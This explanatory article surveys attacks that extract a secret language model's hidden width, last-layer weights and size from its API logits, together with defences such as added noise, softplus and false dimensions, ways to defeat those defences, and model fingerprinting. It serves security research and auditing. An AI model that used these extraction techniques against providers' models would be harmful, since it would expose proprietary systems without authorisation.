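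Noise that is fixed for each prompt is still independent across prompts, so an outsider can counter it with a larger table. The model's singular values grow with $\sqrt{nl}$, while the threshold for detecting them grows only with $(nl)^{1/4}$. To detect directions ten times fainter, the outsider needs 10,000 times as many logits, compared with 100 times as many if the noise were redrawn for each query. Fixing the noise makes the attack much harder but doesn't prevent it.

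### Tests of watermark-style noise

Boyle and colleagues ran their main tests on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. They sent it 10,000 prompts of two random tokens each, altered the logits and looked for the largest drop in the singular values. They counted a defence as successful if the drop no longer gave a realistic estimate of the width.

They assessed quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and with perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, here Llama 3 8B. Lower perplexity is better. The table gives some of their results. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1.

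| Change to the logits | Share of tokens given noise | MMLU score (percent) | Perplexity | Width hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 57.8 | 3.40 | no |
| Add 1 | 25 percent | 54.6 | 3.73 | yes |
| Add 2 | 50 percent | 49.3 | 4.49 | yes |
| Add 3 | 10 percent | 44.8 | 6.43 | yes |
| Add Gaussian noise | 25 percent | 55.3 | 3.58 | yes |
| Softplus only | none | 57.8 | 3.26 | no |
| Softplus, then add 1 | 25 percent | 56.7 | 3.35 | no |
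| Softplus, then subtract 1 | 25 percent | 56.9 | 3.39 | no |
| Softplus, then add Gaussian noise | 25 percent | 56.6 | 3.37 | yes |

Smaller additions failed to hide the width. Adding 0.1 to half the tokens left a clear drop at 4,096, and adding 0.5 still left a bend in the curve there. Adding 1 or 2 left nothing unusual visible. Simple additions that hid the width lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 13 points. On GPT-2, the same kinds of noise raised perplexity from 19.3 to between 20.6 and 66.7.

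Two other defenses failed to hide the width. The first multiplied all of a prompt's logits by one random factor, but rescaling a list of logits doesn't move it out of the output subspace. The second sorted the noise so that the most likely token got the largest value, which keeps the tokens in order. The sorted noise revealed the width even without the logits, probably because bell-shaped noise, once sorted to match roughly bell-shaped logits, is close to a rescaled copy of them.

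### The cost of the softplus version

Boyle and colleagues recommend a version that multiplies each prompt's logits by a random factor between 1 and 4, applies the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, and then adds Gaussian noise to a quarter of the logits. Softplus keeps the tokens in order and stretches the gaps between the top ones, so the noise rarely changes which token ranks first. This is why the MMLU score fell by only about one point.

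However, both quality tests depend mostly on which token the model ranks first. Boyle and colleagues generated the text for the perplexity test at a temperature of 0.1, where the model almost always picks its top choice. The probabilities changed a great deal, with about half of the probability moving to different tokens on average, compared with 14 percent for plain Gaussian noise applied to the same share of tokens. In the toy vocabulary, multiplying the logits by 2.5 and then applying softplus turns probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent into 91, 8 and 1 percent.

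Softplus could also hurt users who sample at temperature 1. Since $e^{\log(1+e^x)} = 1 + e^x$, it adds 1 to every token's weight in the softmax. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the added weight totals 32,000, about the weight of one token with a scaled logit of 10.4. If a prompt's top scaled logit were 10, more than half of the probability would be spread evenly over the whole vocabulary.

The log-probabilities would also be a poor guide to the model's confidence, because the random factor changes from prompt to prompt and customers don't know it. This weakens the case for the defence, which is meant to let a provider keep returning useful log-probabilities. A provider willing to make them this unreliable could simply stop returning them, without changing the generated text.

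### Did anyone test an attacker who adapts?

Boyle and colleagues designed their own attacks on the softplus defenses. They defeated softplus alone by undoing it, and adjusted this attack for the versions that also add or subtract a constant. For example, softplus never gives a negative number, so the lowest value in a list shows how much the provider subtracted. The attacks produced a drop near 3,600 in one setting and a more gradual decline in another. None worked on softplus with Gaussian noise.

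They also tried robust PCA, which splits a table into a low-rank part and a sparse part containing a few large errors. It did no better than ordinary singular values. An averaging attack overcame fresh noise after about 40 repeats but failed against prompt-dependent noise after 50. However, for the prompt-dependent noise they averaged the outputs of different prompts, which shrinks the variation between outputs as much as it shrinks the noise. An attacker would do better to keep every prompt as a separate row in a larger table, but they tested no table with more than 10,000 prompts.

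Their criterion may also count some defences as successful too easily. The paper defines the attack as using the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values, but describes the Mistral-7B experiments as using the largest difference, which a single very large top value can determine. A missing drop also doesn't prove that the width is hidden, because Ellis and colleagues can estimate it from a change in the curve's shape. Their detector would probably need new settings to cope with deliberate noise.

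### False dimensions

Instead of blurring the drop, a provider can move it. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the output projection matrix of GPT-2 Small, at right angles to the existing ones, and fed them with random numbers. The logits become

$$z = Wx + Vg$$

where $V$ holds the extra columns and $g$ is a list of Gaussian random numbers. With 256 extra columns, the singular values dropped at 1,024 instead of near 768. The outsider overestimates the width because the outputs really do vary in 1,024 directions, and nothing in the rank shows that 256 of them carry no information.

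The same method works on the toy model of width 2. The columns of its output matrix are (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), and the vector (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) is at right angles to both. If the random numbers for the three prompts are 1, −1 and 2, adding those multiples of the vector changes the logits to (0.9, 1.9, 3.1, −1), (3.1, 1.1, 3.9, 2) and (1.8, −1.2, 1.2, 3). The first two singular values stay at 6.71 and 3.87, but the third rises from 0 to 0.40. A fourth prompt would add no new direction, so the outsider would conclude that the width is 3.

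The false columns have to be small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged, but large enough to look real. If they are too small, the singular values will drop sharply at the true width. Carlini and colleagues published a plot of the singular values but did not measure the effect on the model's text. The extra computation is modest, since making Llama 3.1 8B look 5,120 wide would take 131 million more weights, about 1.6 percent of the model.

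They describe $g$ simply as random, but fresh random numbers for each query would let an outsider who can see complete outputs find the true width. Repeating a prompt leaves $Wx$ unchanged, so the difference between two outputs lies entirely in the false directions. Several hundred such differences would have rank 256, and subtracting that from the apparent width of 1,024 gives the true width of 768. If the outsider had to piece each list together from thousands of queries, every query would contain different random numbers. The errors would then look like ordinary noise, without a clean drop at 1,024. In both cases the provider would do better to compute $g$ from the prompt with a secret key.

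Some clues would remain, because two prompts that differ by one unimportant word should have similar hidden vectors but unrelated false numbers. An outsider could compare many such pairs and look for directions in which near-identical prompts differ as much as unrelated ones. No one seems to have published a test of this.

The shape of the outputs could also reveal false directions. The matrix $W$ stretches the sphere of normalised hidden vectors into an ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use as a signature to identify a model. The length of the random vector $g$ varies, so outputs with false directions wouldn't lie on an ellipsoid of the apparent width. But fitting an ellipsoid takes about 526,000 complete outputs for a width of 1,024 and 8.4 million for 4,096, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues fitted one for a model of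 width 64 and consider doing so infeasible for production models. A provider could also remove this clue by rescaling $g$ to a fixed length.

### Changing the architecture

Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing the bottleneck by splitting the last layer in two:

$$z = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$$

Here $W_1$ expands the hidden vector to $t$ numbers, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_2$ turns the $t$ numbers into logits. If $t$ is larger than the vocabulary, the logits can vary in every direction, so $h$ cannot be inferred from the rank. $\phi$ is needed because without it $W_2W_1$ would be a single matrix of rank at most $h$.

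For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, an ordinary output matrix has 410 million weights. With $t$ just above 100,000, $W_1$ has about 410 million weights and $W_2$ has 10 billion. Together they have about 25 times as many weights as the ordinary matrix, and more than all of Llama 3.1 8B. Using them in a model of that size would more than double both its weights and the arithmetic needed for each token.

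A smaller $t$ would need far fewer weights and would still mislead an outsider. With $t$ = 8,192, the two matrices have about 853 million weights, and the rank would normally be 8,192. Unlike false dimensions, these extra directions depend on the hidden vector, so near-identical prompts wouldn't expose them. However, the outputs would still lie on a curved surface of at most 4,096 dimensions. A small patch of a curved surface is almost flat, so its dimension can be estimated from neighbouring points. Khilar did this for separate patches in the toy model of rank 40 and got 7 to 8, close to its eight underlying numbers. Doing the same for a large language model would require thousands of prompts with nearly the same hidden vector, which would be hard to find.

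A provider could also lower the rank of the output layer so that the model looks narrower. This saves weights but probably slows training, as it did in Godey and Artzi's experiments. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) discuss switching to a model without the bottleneck (a hidden width smaller than the vocabulary), such as a byte-level model. They call this the most expensive defence because the provider has to train a new model, but note that it would also fix other problems caused by large vocabularies.

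### Comparing the defences

The table covers defences that change the computation. API restrictions are separate, and a provider can combine them with any of these.

| Defence | What an outsider finds | Cost to users | New training? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, fixed for each prompt | no clear drop, unless the table is very large | 2.5 to 13 points on MMLU | no | Mistral-7B and GPT-2, with adapted attacks on Mistral-7B |
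| Softplus, then Gaussian noise | no clear drop | about 1 point on MMLU, and distorted probabilities | no | Mistral-7B, with adapted attacks |
| False dimensions | a width that is too large | probably small, but not measured | no | GPT-2 Small, without adapted attacks |
| Nonlinear layer wider than the vocabulary | nothing about the width | more than double the computation for an 8-billion-weight model | yes | not tested |
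| Nonlinear layer narrower than the vocabulary | the size of the extra layer | about 5 percent more weights for the same model | yes | not tested |

Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between defences that change a model's structure, which mostly suit new models, and those that change its outputs, which a provider can add to a model already in service. For an existing model, false dimensions are the most attractive choice because they add little computation and give the outsider a plausible wrong answer, whereas noise shows the outsider that something is wrong. It is less certain how well false dimensions hide the width, because nobody has yet published a serious attempt to break them.

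Such alterations also make any width measured on a secret model harder to trust. OpenAI confirmed the five widths that Carlini and colleagues found in 2024, so none of those models had been altered this way. Without such confirmation, an outsider who finds a clean drop at 5,120 can't be sure the model is that wide.

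## What does the width reveal about the rest of the model?

An outsider who has measured a model's width will usually want to know the model's size next, meaning its total number of weights. The width is only one of several quantities that determine the size.

### From the width to the number of weights

Ellis and colleagues calculate the size with a formula for the Llama design, which most open models now follow:

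$$P = 2Vh + L\,(2 + 2r + 3f)\,h^2 + (2L+1)\,h$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size and $L$ the number of layers. The first term counts the input embedding matrix and the output projection matrix $W$, which have $Vh$ weights each. The middle term counts the weights inside the layers. In each layer, the attention query and output matrices have $h^2$ weights each. The key and value matrices have $rh^2$ each, which is often smaller because several attention heads share them. The feed-forward step has three matrices that connect the hidden vector to a longer vector of length $fh$. The last term counts the scale factors in the normalisation layers.

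Llama 3.1 8B has a width $h$ of 4,096, 32 layers, a vocabulary of 128,256, a key-value ratio $r$ of 1/4 and a feed-forward ratio $f$ of 3.5. The two vocabulary matrices hold 1.05 billion weights. Each layer holds $13h^2$, or 218 million, so all 32 hold 6.98 billion. The normalisation layers add about 266,000. The total is 8.03 billion, which matches the published figure.

An outsider who knew only the width and the vocabulary size could calculate the first term, about 13 percent of the total. The rest depends on $L$, $r$ and $f$, and the singular values contain no information about them. The ratios $r$ and $f$ matter less than the number of layers, $L$. With the correct width and depth but Llama's ratios, the formula gives 9.1 billion weights for Qwen 3 8B, which has 8.2 billion. Ellis and colleagues look up the ratios for architectures they know and otherwise use Llama's, so someone studying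 a secret model would have to use Llama's.

The number of layers and the use of experts can change the total far more. These five models from Ellis and colleagues' list all have a width of 2,048:

| Model | Layers | Feed-forward size | Experts per layer | Weights (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8,192 | none | 1.24 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 28 | 6,144 | none | 1.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 11,008 | none | 3.09 |
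| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 1,024 each | 64 | 6.92 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 48 | 768 each | 128 | 30.5 |

The largest model has 25 times as many weights as the smallest. Among the dense models, the ratio is only 2.5. In Qwen 3 30B-A3B, the experts hold about 29 billion of the 30.5 billion weights, but each token passes through only eight of the 128 experts in each layer. The model therefore uses 3.4 billion weights per token, which is its active size. An outsider who knew the model's width, depth and vocabulary size, but not that it had experts, would get 3.2 billion from the formula with Llama's ratios. That is close to the active size and about a tenth of the total.

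### Did gpt-3.5-turbo have 7 billion active weights?

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at 4,096. Most known transformers of that width had around 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number of active weights. A very different number would have made the model unusually narrow or wide for its size, and such models often perform worse. They added that the total number of weights could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

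Later models support the general rule. Ellis and colleagues list nine models of width 4,096, all dense, with between 7.3 and 9.7 billion weights. But the rule describes what developers usually do, so it can't exclude an unusual model.

Seven billion weights was a reasonable guess from a width of 4,096, but it was probably too low, mainly because a width of 4,608 fits the measurement better. With that width, 32 layers, Llama's ratios and a vocabulary of about 101,000, the formula gives 9.8 billion weights. More layers or a larger feed-forward step would raise this a great deal. The largest Gemma 2 model, for example, has the same width and 27 billion weights. The measurement is compatible with anything from under 10 billion to nearly 30 billion active weights, and it sets no upper limit on the total number of weights.

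### Timing the model

In the other half of their NightVision attack, Ellis and colleagues try to estimate the missing number of layers by timing the model's responses.

Before a model writes its first token, it has to process the whole prompt. In each layer, attention compares every token in the prompt with the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length $\ell$. Most of the other work grows only in proportion to $\ell$. For a long enough prompt, the time to the first token is therefore roughly

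$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 h + \alpha$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the hardware and software, so the attacker finds them by timing open models whose width and depth are public. The attacker then times the secret model on prompts of many lengths, requesting one token each time, and uses the estimated width to solve for the number of layers, $L$. For example, if a model has the same width as a 32-layer model but its response time grows 1.5 times as fast with prompt length, it should have 48 layers. Finally, the attacker puts the width and the number of layers into the size formula.

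Timing measures only the product of width and depth. If the estimated width is 23 percent too low, the estimated number of layers is 30 percent too high. The two errors partly cancel in the size formula, where the largest term is proportional to $Lh^2$, so the estimated size would be about 23 percent too low. It would be 41 percent too low if the number of layers were right.

When Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width, the errors in depth and size averaged about 50 percent for models with at least 3 billion weights. Some estimates were much better, such as those for Qwen 2.5 7B, which were off by 16 percent for depth and 14 percent for size. Below 3 billion weights, the errors often exceeded 100 percent. When they estimated the width as well, the average errors were about 40 percent for width, 25 percent for depth and 65 percent for size. For a model of 8 billion weights, a 65 percent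 error in size means an estimate of either 2.8 billion or 13.2 billion. Oddly, the depth estimates were more accurate with an estimated width than with the true one. The two averages probably cover different models, and with so few models neither is very reliable.

Taking more measurements hardly reduced the error, which suggests that most of it comes from the timing formula itself. Qwen 3.5 models, for example, replace some of their attention layers with a kind whose computation doesn't grow with the square of the prompt's length, so their timings follow a different line. Some models' context windows are also too short. By Ellis and colleagues' rule for where the squared term dominates, Granite 3.0 8B would need prompts of about 14,600 tokens, but it accepts only 4,096.

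The timing phase uses a fixed 10 million tokens, which would cost about $10 at the price of GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with about $400,000 for the width. But Ellis and colleagues timed models on their own graphics processors, one request at a time. They moved the method from one type of Nvidia chip to another with similar errors, using other models on the second chip to work out the difference in speed. To make the same adjustment, an outsider would need models of known size running on the provider's own hardware, and most providers of secret models don't offer any. A commercial service also handles many requests together, may spread a model over several chips and may reuse work from earlier prompts that begin the same way. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing estimates in varied serving environments or on deployed mixture-of-experts models.

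### Asking the model obscure questions

Testing how many obscure facts a model knows gives an estimate of its size without using its width or any probabilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses facts because a model can't work them out by reasoning and has to store them. Earlier research suggests models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many ask for the founding year of a little-known institution, or for a computer scientist's research area and one piece of their work. Li put these questions to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Li estimates the size of a model whose size is secret by finding where its score falls on this trend.

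Li checked the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the truth, and 86 percent were within a factor of 3. The 90 percent range extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion weights, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the active number. This makes sense because facts can be stored in any expert, including those that a particular question doesn't use. The method therefore complements the width, which is a better guide to the active size. If a model had about 10 billion weights when estimated from its width and 500 billion when estimated from its factual knowledge, it would very probably be a mixture of experts.

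However, a small change in the score changes the size estimate a lot. One percentage point corresponds to about 16 percent in size, so anything else that affects the score also distorts the estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9 percent, which gives estimates of 892 billion and 236 billion weights. The later model refused to answer far more often, and the method counts refusals as wrong answers. Li therefore doesn't conclude that the model shrank, and treats estimates for such cautious models as lower limits.

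The first, less careful version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion weights. Two researchers reran the code for a LessWrong post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and found two main problems. About 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because of researchers with the same name. The code also deducted marks for wrong answers but, contrary to the paper's description, raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero. This raised small models' scores, because they guess wrongly more often, and made the line of scores against size too flat, so a small advantage in score translated into a much larger estimated size. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

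The two researchers didn't believe that number either, and took the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices. Li agreed, and replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without review, and that the method "currently" could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes the penalty and 89 doubtful questions, and gives ranges. Its estimates above a trillion weights still depend on only two open models of that size. The general relationship between size and factual knowledge held up in the checks, so the method can help tell a model of 10 billion weights from one of a trillion.

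| Method | Access needed | What it estimates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and typical proportions | enough scores to find the width | active weights, roughly | wrong by a factor of two or more for unusual designs |
| Width and timing | one log-probability per token, response times, reference models | layers and weights | 65 percent average error in size, on the researchers' own hardware |
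| Factual questions | text | total weights | within a factor of 3.2 for nine models in ten |

Estimates based on price and speed, which Epoch AI has used, are off by about a factor of two or more. None of these methods is nearly as precise as the 2024 attack's measurement of the width.

### What the same outputs reveal about the last layer

The singular value decomposition also gives an outsider most of what there is to know about $W$. The table of logits is $Q = WH$, where $H$ holds the hidden vectors, and the decomposition writes it as $Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. (This $V$ is a matrix, not the vocabulary size.) Keeping only the $h$ non-zero singular values and multiplying both forms by $V$ gives

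$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = WG$$

The outsider can calculate $U\Sigma$. It equals the true matrix $W$ times an unknown square matrix $G$ with $h$ rows and columns.

In the toy model of width 2, the decomposition found the patterns (3, 1, 4, 2) and (1, −3, −2, 4) instead of the columns of $W$, which are (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). The first pattern is three times the first column plus the second column, and the second pattern is the first column minus three times the second column. Apart from scale, these multipliers are the entries of $G$.

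Some properties of the model don't depend on $G$. In the toy model, the logit of token 1 is always the average of the logits of tokens 3 and 4, as the outputs for all three prompts show. Token 1 can therefore never be the single most likely token. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an outsider who knows the output subspace can look for such tokens in a real model, whereas finding them previously seemed to require $W$. Forcing a model to write such a token might make it behave unexpectedly.

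Carlini and colleagues also showed how to narrow down $G$, using the ellipsoid that $W$ produces from the sphere of normalised hidden vectors. Suppose a model of width 2 has hidden vectors of length 1, and $W$ stretches one direction by 3 and the other by 2. The outputs then lie on an ellipse 6 units long and 4 wide. Fitting the ellipse reveals both stretches and their directions in the output. But a circle looks the same after any turn, so the ellipse doesn't show which point on the circle produced which output. A rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, remains unknown.

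For a width of 4,096, this halves the number of unknowns in $G$, from 16.8 million to 8.4 million. It also reveals the lengths of the token vectors (the rows of $W$) and the angles between them, because rotation changes neither. An outsider could then see which tokens the model represents similarly.

Fitting an ellipsoid takes much more data and computation than finding the subspace. Carlini and colleagues showed that it works on the very small model Pythia 14M, but considered it prohibitive for large production models. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Recovering babbage-002's matrix without the ellipsoid would have cost about $12 in 2024. Finlayson and colleagues also roughly extrapolated that the fitting itself would take thousands of years on 64 processor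 cores for a typical model with 70 billion weights.

### Why no query can find the rotation

Someone with unlimited money and time still couldn't find the rotation. Let $O$ be any rotation, and replace $W$ with $WO^{\top}$ and every hidden vector $x$ with $Ox$. Since $O^{\top}O$ is the identity matrix, the logits are

$$WO^{\top}Ox = Wx$$

They are the same for every prompt, so no prompt can distinguish the two versions, and neither can any statistical analysis of the outputs.

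This argument requires that some real model have the rotated hidden vectors, and Carlini and colleagues prove that one always does. Each layer takes the hidden vector, computes an adjustment and adds it. If every adjustment is rotated and each layer's input weights are changed to undo the rotation, each layer does the same calculation as before in new coordinates. Normalisation doesn't interfere, because a rotation preserves a vector's length. (For models with LayerNorm, the rotation must also preserve, up to sign, the direction in which all entries are equal, since LayerNorm removes the vector's component in that direction.) A matrix that stretched the vectors would change their lengths, which is why the ellipsoid can rule it out.

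An attacker therefore doesn't need the missing rotation, because a copy of the model with rotated weights would give the same outputs as the original.

Carlini and colleagues mention one possible way to find the exact matrix. Quantising a model to 4 or 8 bits limits each weight to a small set of values. Rotating the matrix would nearly always move its entries off those values, so in principle only one version fits. Finding that version means solving a kind of integer problem that is very hard in general, and some encryption schemes rely on similar problems being hard. This case might be easier, but Carlini and colleagues didn't try it.

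### What stays hidden below the last layer

An outsider who knows $W$ up to a change of coordinates can also calculate the final hidden vector for any prompt, in the same coordinates. The next layer down is harder to recover because it is nonlinear and the outsider can't see its inputs. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover it.

Khilar argues that the outputs often don't contain the missing information. The example is the earlier toy network of width 64 that filled only 40 of its directions. Its inputs vary in only eight directions and pass through a feed-forward step of 32 neurons. The first matrix of that step has 2,048 weights, but 1,792 of its degrees of freedom, or 87.5 percent, affect only its response to directions the inputs never use. Changing those leaves every output the same.

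The outputs don't determine the inner width either. Khilar added two neurons that read the input in the same way and had exactly opposite output weights, so they cancelled out. The step then had 34 neurons instead of 32 but produced the same outputs. At best, the outputs can reveal the smallest number of neurons that would produce them. The inner width corresponds to the feed-forward size in Llama 3.1 8B, which is 14,336, so $f$ in the size formula has to be a guess.

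These examples show that perfect recovery is impossible in general, but they probably exaggerate the difficulty for a trained model. Language models use nearly all of their hidden directions, at least in the final layer, so the share of weights that don't matter should be much smaller than 87.5 percent. Training is also unlikely to produce two neurons that cancel exactly. The practical obstacles for a commercial language model are the same ones that rule out the cryptographers' attacks on small ReLU networks. Khilar leaves a proof of impossibility for realistic architectures as an open problem.

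Longer outputs don't give a simple way around this. Suppose each row of a table lists a model's logits after one prompt, followed by its logits after the same prompt with various continuations added. Each block of columns, one for the prompt alone and one for each continuation, has rank at most $h$, because the same matrix $W$ produces every block. But the model computes a new hidden vector after each continuation, so the rank of the whole table could be many times $h$. Golowich and colleagues reported in 2025 that logits over longer sequences nevertheless have a low approximate rank. The last layer alone can't explain this, so the low rank must reflect something the model has learned about how continuations relate to one another. It is a property of the whole network's behaviour and doesn't give the size of any inner layer.

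### Using the outputs to identify a model

The output subspace depends on every entry of $W$, so two models of the same width almost never share it. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2024 to use the subspace as a model's signature. To test whether a model produced a list of scores, an auditor checks how far the list lies from that model's subspace. In the toy model, the third logit must be the sum of the first two and the fourth must be their difference, so the list (5, 2, 7, 3) passes and (5, 2, 7, 4) fails.

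"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" tested whether the subspace containing a model's outputs can identify the model, using Pythia 70M, which has public copies saved throughout training. An output from the copy saved after 120,000 steps fitted that copy's subspace and none of the others tested, including those saved just before and after it. An auditor doesn't need to know the prompt to run this test, so a hidden system prompt can't disguise the model. But a dishonest provider could change the subspace by slightly retraining somebody else's model, so a failed match doesn't rule out copying.

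Besides distinguishing partial updates from full retraining, the subspace might show whether a provider used LoRA, a common way to retrain a model with little compute by adding a low-rank matrix to some of the weights. Applying LoRA to $W$ would change the subspace in only a few dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern, but they had no efficient way to detect it.

Someone who has extracted the subspace can forge this signature. For example, they could invent (10, 1, 11, 9), which satisfies both rules of the toy model although the model never produced it. The ellipsoid makes forgery harder. If the toy model normalised its hidden vectors so that their squared length was always 5, the squares of the first two logits would have to add up to 5. The list (2, 1, 3, 1) would pass this test, but the invented list would fail.

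In their 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the subspaces of the others, so that they could distinguish the models only by their ellipsoids. The outputs were always several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them than to any other. The test also distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

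Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the ellipsoid in legal disputes. The law could require a provider to give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the answer's scores against the ellipsoid. A match would be strong evidence that the provider's model produced the scores, because an outsider could not feasibly forge them. A forger could still save genuine outputs and rearrange them to spell out a different text. Finlayson and colleagues propose catching this by checking whether each list of scores is consistent with the words before it, since the scores contain a great deal of information about the prompt.

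To provide this evidence, however, the user would need thousands of scores for at least one token, and no large provider is known to return that many. Twenty log-probabilities per token aren't enough, because some point in a subspace of 4,096 dimensions will match almost any 20 numbers. The signature match would also fail if the provider added noise or false dimensions to the outputs to hide the width, unless it told the auditor how to undo the changes.

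### A vulnerability or a way to check on providers?

The two groups that discovered the leak in 2024 agree on how it works but disagree on whether it should be closed. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a security failure, in which two harmless-looking API options together exposed part of a secret model. They suggest that a stolen last layer might also reveal what a provider's fine-tuning service changes. They leave open how dangerous such attacks are, and whether such attacks add to the existing risk that a rival will train a copy on the model's answers.

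Finlayson and colleagues think that the benefits outweigh the harms, since customers who can detect changes have more reason to trust a provider.

So far, the evidence supports their view that the width and the last layer are of little use to a competitor. Khilar's June 2026 paper still describes the attack as confined to one layer, and the leak isn't known to have led to the theft of anything more valuable. Their case is weaker for full outputs, which make it easier to reconstruct hidden prompts or train an imitation. They reply that these threats already existed and that their methods only make the attacks more efficient. But cost was the main protection against these attacks, and knowing the subspace makes each new full output far cheaper to obtain.

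The benefits also depend less on the leak than they did in 2024. A customer who only wants to know whether a model has changed can use Chauvin and colleagues' much cheaper test. Identifying the source of a single answer still requires the subspace or the ellipsoid, but a provider could give these to an auditor without letting every customer extract them. The auditor would learn the width and the last layer up to a rotation, and the provider could keep the other layers secret.
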